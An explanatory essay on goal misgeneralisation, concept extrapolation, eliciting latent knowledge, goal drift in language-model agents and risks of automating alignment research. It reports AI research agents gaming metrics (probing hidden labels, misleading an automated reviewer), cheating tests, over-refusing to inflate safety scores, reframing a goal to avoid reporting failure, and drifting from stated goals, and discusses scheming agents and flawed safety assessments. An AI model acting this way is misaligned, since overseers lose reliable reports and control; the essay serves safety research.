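The supervisor has to decide what she meant by honesty because nothing she said earlier covers the new cases. A goal that a system learned in training also leaves some new cases undecided, and the system may decide them without asking anyone. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the learned goal matches the intended one in training but not in new situations, where the system still pursues it competently.

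### Coins, lines and gems

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; conference version 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and dodges obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training, on 100,000 generated levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

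An agent that aimed for the coin and one that aimed to go right would have behaved identically in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. An agent's competence doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because the theorems for inferring a world model from competence take the agent's goal as given.

The system had learned another stand-in for the coin besides "go right." Its critic, the part that estimated how much reward was still to come, gave its highest estimates at the end wall. To test whether the actor, the part that chose the moves, was aiming for the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 trials. A tester who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have wrongly concluded that it was to reach the wall.

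Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to an ontology shift. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. They count this as misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines. The training left that open, because the target had always been both yellow and a line.

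More varied training reduces goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, it fell sharply when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level learned to find coins throughout the level. But designers have to know in advance which features that occur together in training might later occur separately.

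There is less evidence of this kind about language models. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts a test of Gopher, an early DeepMind model, which had learned to ask for missing values before evaluating an expression. When no values were missing, it still asked a redundant question. Feedback on each step of a model's reasoning might expose some errors sooner, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for it comes mainly from mathematics. That evidence doesn't show that anyone could detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. Researchers are also trying to predict an agent's goals from its training history. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents from over 100 training pipelines, each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

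### Armstrong's concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong calls the breakdown of the features or concepts behind a goal "model splintering". In the AXRP interview, he places cases on a continuum, from a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to a complete change of ontology. He calls extending the goal beyond such a breakdown "concept extrapolation". The system detects that features which used to occur together no longer do, generates alternative versions of its goal, and then either chooses cautiously among them or asks a person.

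His team's first benchmark used pictures of faces. In the labelled images, every smiling face had the word "happy" written on it, and every other face had "sad". The system was then given images in which the word and the expression disagreed. To pass, it had to produce separate candidate interpretations of the labels, one based on the expression and one on the text.

It is less obvious how a system should select which candidate goals to consider. Armstrong's example is an image of one handwritten zero above another, with the label "zero". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of each zero would also predict the label. A later image of a zero above a one would be a reason to separate top from bottom, while digits whose left and right halves don't match would be a reason to separate left from right. The unlabelled data therefore determine which rival goals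 are worth considering, and a system can't prepare for a split it hasn't encountered.

To choose cautiously among candidate readings of a goal, Armstrong suggests combining them with diminishing returns, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose one plan scores 9 on the first reading and 1 on the second, while another scores 4 on both. With simple addition, the first plan wins by 10 to 8. Adding logarithms ranks plans by the product of their scores, so the second wins by 16 to 9. This method works badly when the readings are opposites. The interviewer imagined someone who wants a high bank balance until a certain date and a low one afterwards. Armstrong replied that such a reading should be ignored unless there is some evidence for it, and he called the mixing rule a placeholder.

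Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested the approach on the game. Their algorithm, ACE, recorded what the agent saw at the start of 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward there. It compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. One version of the agent then pursued the average of the two. For another version, a person looked at one image for each candidate and picked the right one, which gave the system a single bit of information. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels:

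| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule that keeps moving right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, averaging the two goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.70% |

The fixed rule shows how often an agent hits the coin by accident. The ordinary agent beat it by 3.6 percentage points, and the ACE agent with human help by 16.2. That is a large gain from one human answer, given that 2 per cent of Langosco and colleagues' training set would be about 2,000 levels.

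But unlike the ordinary agent, the ACE agent also trained for 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using its own estimate of the reward. Some of the gain may come from this extra practice. A fairer comparison would include an agent that practised on the same levels with "go right" as its reward. The ACE agent did turn back for a coin in a level where the ordinary agent stayed stuck against the wall, which is some evidence that practice doesn't explain the whole gain. The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels.

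Armstrong said in 2022 that his company, Aligned AI, was writing up its image method for publication and hoped to extend the work to agents. The CoinRun paper extended it to agents, but it calls ACE proprietary and only outlines how it works, so outsiders can't reproduce the result from this description. The paper also says that later versions will choose between the candidate goals without human input. That would save a little effort in CoinRun, but after an ontology shift, choosing between candidates may be the value question people most need to answer themselves.

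### Eliciting latent knowledge

A system might also have information that people can't check, such as whether a plan had a hidden side effect. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the system to report that information. The standard example, from the Alignment Research Center, is a vault that contains a diamond. One model, the predictor, takes a plan for operating the vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A second model, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal computations to answer the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People train the reporter on cases they can label themselves.

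This is a translation problem, because the predictor's ontology may have nothing labelled "diamond". The intended reporter is a direct translator, which finds whatever in the predictor corresponds to the diamond and reports on it. But training could also produce a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the cameras would answer. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the lens, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

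Both reporters get every label right as long as the people labelling the cases make no mistakes. If people mislabel 20 cases out of 1,000, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 980, so training favours the wrong one. Preferring simple reporters may not exclude the simulator. Simulating people is complicated, but as one forum reader pointed out, the translator may be complicated too if it has to interpret a very large predictor.

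Armstrong is more hopeful about a related case, in which an AI learns from videos of happy people. The goal "produce videos like these" fits the data best. He believes that if we rule out that goal, the next simplest explanation will be the happiness of actual people, although he says he has not proved it.

A reporter is hard to test on the questions that matter most, because a tester needs the right answers to score it. One solution is to use questions that the tester can answer but the people who label the training data can't. The tester can then count how often the reporter gives the true answer and how often it repeats the labellers' mistakes. Sturgeon and colleagues relied on a similar advantage in their role-playing study, where they knew which of the characters' beliefs were false.

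### Can a finite set of labels fix a concept?

An argument from the alignment forums holds that if a reporter can safely generalise even slightly, it may be able to generalise much further than seems possible. It concerns automated ontology identification, a procedure that takes a predictor and a finite set of labelled cases and returns a reporter with two guarantees:

- Safety: the reporter never answers yes when the true answer is no.
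- Generalisation: it answers yes to at least one case outside the labelled set.

The safety guarantee means that any new yes must be correct. One can therefore add that case to the labelled set, train another reporter on the larger set, and repeat. Suppose a suitable predictor is always available while some true yes remains unlabelled. Then the process can stop only after it has found every yes, and it is right to answer no to everything else. Labels for a few easy cases would have settled all the hard ones. (The argument doesn't show that the process would get that far, and the people who proposed it were still looking for an impossibility proof.)

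This is puzzling because extending a concept often depends on what people value. Suppose a surgical robot could turn a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs would all work, but it would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. Someone who had labelled only ordinary dogs as healthy or unhealthy would want the reporter not to call the mirrored dog healthy. But nobody minds if a diamond becomes its mirror image, or if the surgeon just turns the dog around. To treat these cases differently, the reporter seems to need information about what people value in dogs and diamonds, which the labels don't contain.

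One reply is that the argument is circular, because if every case has a true answer, something has already settled how the concept extends. A reporter could instead answer "ambiguous", and a planner could choose only plans that get a clear yes, much as the conservative rule for new concepts requires. The people who proposed the argument replied that recognising an ambiguous case also takes knowledge of values. For example, a labeller who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would have seen nothing unusual about the dog.

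A more convincing reply is that the argument begins with questions that have objective answers and ends with cases in which the question itself has become unclear. A suitable predictor may well exist for every case of the first kind, but there is little reason to expect one for the second. On this view, labels can teach a reporter to answer factual questions that are too hard for people, such as whether a thief has swapped the diamond for a copy, but they can't settle whether a vault cut in half is still "the vault".

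Real procedures would also have no perfect safety guarantee. If each round had a 1 per cent chance of adding a false yes, 200 rounds would have an 87 per cent chance of adding at least one, and every later reporter would learn from it.

### Goal drift in language-model agents

Researchers have also measured whether agents keep to a goal over a long task when the concepts in the goal stay the same. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. The models then received news stories and emails in favour of the other goal. The drift score is the drop in the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal, compared with an undisturbed run. A drop from 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2.

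The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs in each setting. After 30 steps under pressure, agents whose instructions simply stated the goal had average drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit, and 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. Telling agents that the stated goal was their only one greatly reduced the drift.

The agents had more trouble when they had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to the original one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps on the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying the right stocks even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens of text, though it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones. Arike and colleagues suspected that the agents were copying their own earlier behaviour, but they call their evidence for this only suggestive. When they replaced the temporary phase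 with meaningless filler of the same length, drift mostly fell, so length alone wasn't the main cause.

Newer models drifted much less on the same task. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 steps in GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Qwen3-235B. They then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, and only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to the goal. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first, most models recovered. Inherited drift matters for AI-run research because one agent will often continue from another's notes.

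These scores may partly reflect ambiguous instructions. Agents often invested new money correctly but kept shares that their predecessor had bought. When Menon and colleagues stated explicitly that the budget included shares the fund already held, GPT-5 mini's adherence went from imperfect to consistent. It had apparently interpreted the original instructions differently.

Agents may also drift towards values they acquired in training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, 2026) gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row, with ten runs per setting. In one setting, the instructions put speed ahead of security, while comments in the code gave arguments for security. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction in every run at first, but by the ninth task it broke it in all of them. It drifted little when the instructions put security first and the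 comments supported speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke the speed instruction, and Grok Code Fast 1 did so in only one run. But in another setting, Grok drifted away from an instruction to protect privacy.

None of these agents had to revise what "profit" or "security" meant, so the results are evidence of value drift without an ontology shift. Anyone measuring the effect of a new concept would have to separate that effect from this kind of drift.

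### An experiment with a new concept

The experiments so far have not required an agent to form a new concept and then apply a goal stated in its old ones. In the CoinRun, maze and face experiments, people chose which features to separate. ACE had to find the distinction itself, but didn't then use it to do research. Such an experiment would be feasible with current language-model agents.

The experimenters could build a simulated laboratory with invented substances, so that an agent couldn't rely on chemistry from its training data. They would tell the agent to keep a tank full of velm, a blue liquid that makes seedlings grow. Velm would be an equal mixture of two liquids, a blue one and one that feeds plants, but at first it would behave as a single substance. The agent would then get a centrifuge and prediction problems that it could solve well only by working out that there were two liquids.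 Finally, suppliers would start selling the liquids separately, and the agent would have to fill the tank. The experimenters would record what it bought, whether it asked anyone first, and whether its report mentioned the choice.

They would need independent evidence that the agent had formed the concept. It should predict the behaviour of mixtures it had never seen, and reuse the distinction in a different problem, such as explaining why some pipes corrode. They would also need several comparison groups:

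- Agents that do equally long research without discovering a new concept, to measure ordinary drift.
- Agents that read in a single sentence that velm is two liquids, to separate forming a concept from learning a fact. Another group could acquire it as a trained new word, as in neologism learning.
- Agents that discover a split in something irrelevant to the goal, such as the glass of the tank.

All the agents should also get some orders that only the original mixture can fill, to check that they can still do the job. Without this check, the experimenters could mistake incompetence for a changed goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a similar check, which scores agents both on levels where the true goal and the proxy agree and on levels where they differ.

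Two further details would make the results easier to interpret. The experimenters should decide beforehand whether the tank is for dyeing cloth or feeding plants, with half the runs for each, and reveal the purpose only if the agent asks. An agent that guesses will be right about half the time, so the experimenters can measure how much asking helps. They should also vary which liquid is cheaper. If agents mostly buy whichever is cheaper and call it velm, they are choosing the convenient reading.

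Suppose 20 per cent of the agents that learned no new concept, and 40 per cent of those that discovered one, bought a single liquid without mentioning the choice. The experimenters would need about 80 runs in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That is eight times as many as Menon and colleagues used in each stock-trading setting, but each run could be short.

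The most informative comparison would be between agents that discovered the two liquids and agents that only read about them. If both groups behaved alike, researchers could study rebinding with much less work by telling models about new distinctions. If the discoverers more often made the choice without mentioning it, tests that only tell models about a distinction would underestimate the risk from AI systems that do their own research. The experimenters would still have to plant a concept that people understand, because otherwise they couldn't score the result.

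## Observation: how today's AI research systems use concepts and metrics

The velm experiment would deliberately introduce a new concept and record what happened to the goal. Developers built today's AI research systems to get results, so the systems' records contain evidence of such effects only by chance. We can still ask who supplied each system's goal, metric and vocabulary, and whether the system introduced a concept that anyone else then used.

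### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small language model, the teacher, labels examples, sometimes incorrectly. The agents have to use those labels to train a larger model, the student, without seeing the correct labels. In the main task, each label marks one of two chatbot replies as better.

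The researchers scored each attempt by performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches if it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0. A student that reaches 65 per cent has recovered 5 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so its PGR is 0.25.

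Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. With the accuracies above, a PGR of 0.23 would correspond to an accuracy of 64.6 per cent, and 0.97 to 79.4 per cent.

This comparison favors the agents. They spent a combined 800 hours on the problem and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test. Results outside that test are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best had 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it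 made no significant difference. Anthropic calls that method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored only 0.78.

People supplied the problem, the data and the measure, PGR. They also gave each agent a different starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. The directions were vague, but without them the agents soon settled on a few approaches and reached a little under three times the human score. The choice of PGR also mattered, because it determined what counted as progress in every direction. Clark (2026) overlooked this in *Import AI 454* and saw proposing directions as the only meaningful role left to people in this research.

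### Ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues used the same kind of score for a wider range of goals. For each benchmark, they calculated the percentage by which a method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. If a perfect score is 1, for example, a rise from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75 per cent of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the AI researchers tried to raise the geometric mean of the results, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. If a method closes 80, 80 and 10 per cent of the gaps on three benchmarks, the geometric mean is 40 per cent, while the ordinary average is about 57 per cent.

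These are the ten failures, with the share of the gap that Chen and colleagues report for the best method on each:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
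| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in an adversarial disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% |
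| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

The benchmarks were narrower than these names suggest. The deception benchmarks were three parts of MASK, Ren and colleagues' test of whether models lie under pressure. The power-seeking benchmarks included choices in text-adventure games, and the social-bias benchmarks included a measure of how much agency a model attributed to men and women in letters of reference.

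The results depended heavily on the number of benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark but 2 per cent on another, and on a third it did worse than no training at all. In the main runs, which used several benchmarks, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a further benchmark that the AI researchers never saw. A set of proxies that people had chosen carefully therefore seemed to capture something of the underlying concept that a single proxy missed.

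Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean better behaviour. Chen and colleagues also audited the trained models with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the worst of it from 1 to 10. On deception, the untrained model was rated 7.5, the model trained with a mid-ranked method 5.4, and the model trained with the winning method 5.7, so the winning method had no visible advantage over the mid-ranked one. The pattern for prompt injection was nearly the same. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they can't tell whether the gains stopped or became too small to detect.

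### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had each worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on one of the ten failures. The ideas covered seven failures, and the contributors could spend up to eight hours on each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the AI researchers took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

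Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a direct comparison. The AI result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it is partly due to luck. The people never saw a score, so they couldn't revise their ideas. The geometric mean makes this a serious disadvantage, because an idea that improves two benchmarks and leaves the third unchanged scores zero. An AI researcher could see which benchmark hadn't improved and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while also preserving the model's general abilities.

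In another test, 30 runs began with one of the human ideas and 30 runs let the AI researchers choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that human directions helped their agents, but those directions were vague and each agent had a different one. In trial runs, Wen and colleagues found that giving the agents a list of specific ideas written in advance by Claude made them do much worse.

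### What the winning methods consisted of

The winning method against deception was called "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing". It trains the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement planted in them is true. If the prompt states that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the model learns to correct it, and if it has Canberra instead, the model learns to carry on. The model supplies the correct answers itself, when asked without pressure. Further examples teach it to keep following harmless instructions about format, so that it doesn't learn to contradict everything it reads.

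The best human idea for deception had the same core, training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure. Earlier papers had used that technique against sycophancy and other biases. The winning method for sycophancy also combined known techniques. It pushed the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with sycophancy, then trained the unaltered model to imitate the altered one.

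Of all 1,601 methods, 56 per cent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and 28 per cent on preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. For most failures, one technique dominated. For example, 95 per cent of the methods for power seeking used preference optimisation. Chen and colleagues call this a "method monoculture" and attribute it to the dominant literature on each failure.

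Starting from different ideas didn't prevent the loss of variety. In a test on jailbreaks, some teams began with five different human ideas, but their lead in variety disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, the diversity of methods had fallen to about 0.4 bits out of a possible 3, the same as if 92 per cent of the methods came from one family and the rest from one other.

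### Whether any of the ideas were new concepts

Combining known techniques can still produce something original, so Chen and colleagues had three Claude models search the web for earlier work and then rate how novel the ideas were, from 1 to 100. By this measure, the AI researchers' winning methods were about as original as the human ideas, scoring 39 versus 36 for sycophancy and 42 versus 41 for power seeking.

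The ratings rose further in two extra runs, in which an AI researcher could train a model only if a judge rated its idea surprising enough. The winning methods scored 64 and 66, though some of that rise came from the filter itself, which let through only ideas with high ratings of this kind. In the Petri audits, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. The ratings don't show whether anyone had formed a new concept, because an unusual combination of old techniques can be just as surprising.

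Wen and colleagues go further, describing some of their agents' ideas as "alien", meaning that people wouldn't have considered them. They give a method called Overlap Density as an example. But *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) had introduced a quantity with that name for the same problem more than a year earlier. That quantity tracks how many training examples contain both an easy pattern, which a weak model can learn, and a hard one, which only a stronger model can. The agents' method ranks examples by how well the teacher's label fits the student's internal representation, then trains on the top half. This specific method may be new, but the name and the general approach of looking for especially useful examples probably came from people.

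Another of the agents' methods used "epiplexity", a word that *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) coined in January for the structural information that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. In the agents' method, an example's epiplexity is the drop in the student's training loss between the first and last time the student sees that example. The two quantities are related but not the same. This is a small example of an existing word taking on a new meaning in an AI system's work, and it did no harm because the agents' goal didn't contain the word.

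King gives a broader reason to expect current systems to form few new concepts. He observes that people largely decide in advance a system's objectives, the actions it may take, and the language in which it states its hypotheses, and he argues that a scientist can discover only what its language can represent. On his scale of scientific autonomy, which runs from 0 to 5, a level 3 system chooses and runs experiments within a question that people have defined. This describes both Wen's and Chen's agents fairly well. Systems create new concepts only at level 5.

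The point about language applies best to older systems. Adam, a robot scientist that King and others built to study yeast genes, stated its hypotheses in formal logic. An agent based on a language model can define any quantity it can describe in English or compute with a program, as the epiplexity method shows. The main limit on such an agent is that a new definition has to raise a fixed score within hours, which favours small improvements to known techniques over concepts that might prove useful later.

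### Research without a score to raise

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without a fixed score. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers by human researchers. For each question, the agent had six days and a $3,000 budget for model use to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One or two of the researchers who wrote each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper.

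Without help, the agents fixed faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like the ones they had started with themselves. But they rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

One of the questions was about the personas that language models adopt, and the agent had to decide for itself which traits to study and how to measure them. The reviewer thought the agent had picked the traits by hand and that one of its measures was weak and possibly circular. An AI reviewer the agent consulted had raised a similar problem, asking how a fixed list of words could measure verbosity rather than topic. In the studies by Wen and Chen, people had dealt with questions like this before the agents started.

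The other question required a detector that would warn when a model for tabular data meets data unlike its training data. The agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within fourteen hours, and did not look for a seventh, though it had more than four days left. It wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. The reviewer called this a fallacious "proof by example". Kirgis and colleagues describe it as reframing the goal.

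This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a goal change during research, but a new concept didn't cause it. The agent knew throughout what a detector was. It gave up building one and answered an easier question, as a discouraged student might. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have contributed, because the agent had to submit a paper and couldn't report failure.

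Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. A repeat of the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in mostly the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, whose AI research abilities the company had deliberately limited, so later systems may do better.

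### Mathematical results

Mathematics is a more promising place to look for new concepts, because a proof often needs definitions that the problem doesn't mention. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results that an unreleased version of its Astra model had produced on long-standing open problems. Quartz (2026) reported that the release included a 249-page manuscript and versions of all ten proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. None of the Lean proofs contained the placeholder that marks an unproved step.

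This was a considerable advance on February, when the company published its model's attempts at ten research problems set by specialists. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warned that those attempts were hard to verify without expert review. The August results don't show how reliable the model is, however. OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each problem, but Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

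Mathematicians had stated all these problems in terms they already understood, and a problem's statement fixes the goal. New definitions in a proof are abbreviations, so an AI system could introduce many of them without unsettling the goal, as long as the formal statement matches the problem people had in mind. People still have to check that the formal definitions are the right ones, because Lean checks only whether the conclusion follows from them.

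It will take time to find out whether any definition in the proofs is a useful new concept. By Cao and Yang's conditions, it would have to help with a whole family of problems, and the best evidence would be mathematicians adopting it in their own work. An earlier result, from May, disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says that result has begun to influence mathematicians' work in this way, but a result can inspire further work without adding a concept.

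### Gaming and other failures

Most of the misbehaviour in these studies was metric gaming. In the study by Wen and colleagues, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. On coding tasks, where the student had to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs and read off the results. Some agents worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the entries.

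The line between a legitimate method and a trick wasn't always obvious. One legitimate method, with a PGR of 0.93, also relied heavily on patterns inside the student, although it made some use of the teacher's labels. The researchers accepted methods that drew on what the student already knew, but not ones that exploited quirks of the dataset. They drew this line using the concepts they had started with, and the agents had no new concept of supervision that would have moved it.

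Chen and colleagues excluded 39 runs for cheating. In 26 of them, the AI researcher resubmitted an unchanged method. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved its plans. Some runs involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three in its ranking.

A different problem appeared when AI researchers tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a larger model. The method with the highest safety score, 48, made the model refuse too many harmless requests, and the best method that avoided this scored only 22. Chen and colleagues had expected excessive refusals and set a limit on them in advance. The AI researchers needn't have intended to cheat, since a model that refuses too much will also tend to score well when the metric is based on refusing harmful requests.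 People could recognise this flaw in the metric because they already knew the difference between a safe model and an unhelpful one.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming. Their agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them, although some collaborators thought that settling so quickly for a negative result was similar to gaming.

None of these studies traces a failure to a concept that an AI system had formed, but nobody was looking for one. To find such a failure, someone would have to show that the goal was clear before the concept appeared, that the agent then used the concept to interpret the goal, and that it would have acted differently without the concept. Chen and colleagues' monitors searched for cheating and checked that each method's code matched its written description. An AI researcher that redefined honesty and used the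 new definition in both the code and the description would have passed that check, but it would have gained nothing, because a separate program calculated the score using the definition that people had chosen.

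## When AI researchers revise the concepts of alignment itself

An AI researcher could gain a lot by redefining honesty if it also supplied the definition behind its score.

In most fields, an AI system can revise its concepts without changing how people judge the system. If it invents a better concept of wear for designing gears, buyers will still find out how long the gears last. Alignment research is different because people use words such as "honest" and "scheming" both to define success in the research and to decide whether they can trust the researcher. An AI system that redefines honesty while studying another model may later write reports that people check for honesty using the system's own definition.

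### How a flawed concept could spread

Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people study the next. The result is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. The estimate has to be calibrated, so that about nine in ten agents given a 90 per cent probability are in fact not scheming. If the probability is high enough, the developers release the new agent, which helps to assess its successor. In a footnote, they add that when the new agent will also do alignment research, the assessment must estimate whether anyone will be able to judge that research well enough to produce the next assessment.

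Some of this work is crisp, meaning it has clear criteria for success, like proving a theorem. Other tasks are fuzzy, though some of these are easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably recognise a bus in a photograph even if they can't state the rule. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One such task is deciding what a proxy, such as an honesty test, implies about the property people care about. Another is combining pieces of evidence that may share the same mistake.

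A shared concept can cause such a mistake. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an agent is scheming, and each of ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰ to 1). But if all ten rely on the same concept of scheming, and the last nine add no evidence to the first, the odds are only 2 to 1, which leaves a one-in-three chance that the agent is scheming.

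At an early stage of automation, people set the targets and write the assessments. Bowkis and colleagues forecast a later stage in which agents do much of both jobs and people act more like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. The agents' assessments would resemble human ones at first, then drift towards unfamiliar concepts. If an agent devised a metric such as performance gap recovered, any flaw in it would probably be harder to spot than one in a human-made metric, and all later research that optimised against the metric would inherit the flaw.

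Flaws would be harder to spot partly because training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the rest. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model taking it.

Even an agent that isn't scheming could adopt a bad concept and convince everyone of it. Bowkis and colleagues report no experiment, but they cite findings that models mislead people on hard tasks. On impossible coding tasks, for instance, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time. Testers caught that behaviour, so it doesn't show that a flawed concept has ever spread undetected through AI-run research.

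In most sciences, later results would eventually expose such a concept, but in alignment, developers may release a dangerous agent first. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes the underlying trade-off, which is that the more directly a test shows what a powerful agent will do, the less safe the test tends to be.

A forum reader of Bowkis and colleagues thought they had overestimated the danger of false confidence. The reader argued that people who know AI-written research contains mistakes will trust it less, so millions of AI papers might persuade them only as much as thousands of human ones would. The main harm would then be slow progress. This argument is good when a claim may be false, but weaker when the claim's meaning has changed. Someone who reads that a model is 85 per cent honest, and cautiously assumes the true figure is 75, still doesn't know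 what the percentage measures.

### Four honesty scores for one model

A simplified version of the honesty example shows how much the choice of definition can matter. Suppose an AI researcher finds that two concepts work better than the old concept of "belief". Concept A is whatever best predicts what a model says when nobody is pressing it, and concept B is whatever best predicts what it does. A model might tell a user that last night's backup worked. If it also says so in neutral conversation, the statement matches A. But if it then makes a fresh copy before deleting anything, it is acting as if the backup had failed, so the statement doesn't match B.

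The researcher checks 100 of the model's statements. Sixty match both concepts, 25 match only A, and 15 match only B. It also tries two training methods. Method 1 turns the 15 statements that matched only B into statements that match only A. Method 2 turns the 25 that matched only A into statements that match both. The model's honesty score depends on which concept a statement has to match:

| An honest statement must match | Before training | After method 1 | After method 2 |
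|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 100% | 85% |
| B | 75% | 60% | 100% |
| Both | 60% | 60% | 85% |
| Either | 100% | 100% | 100% |

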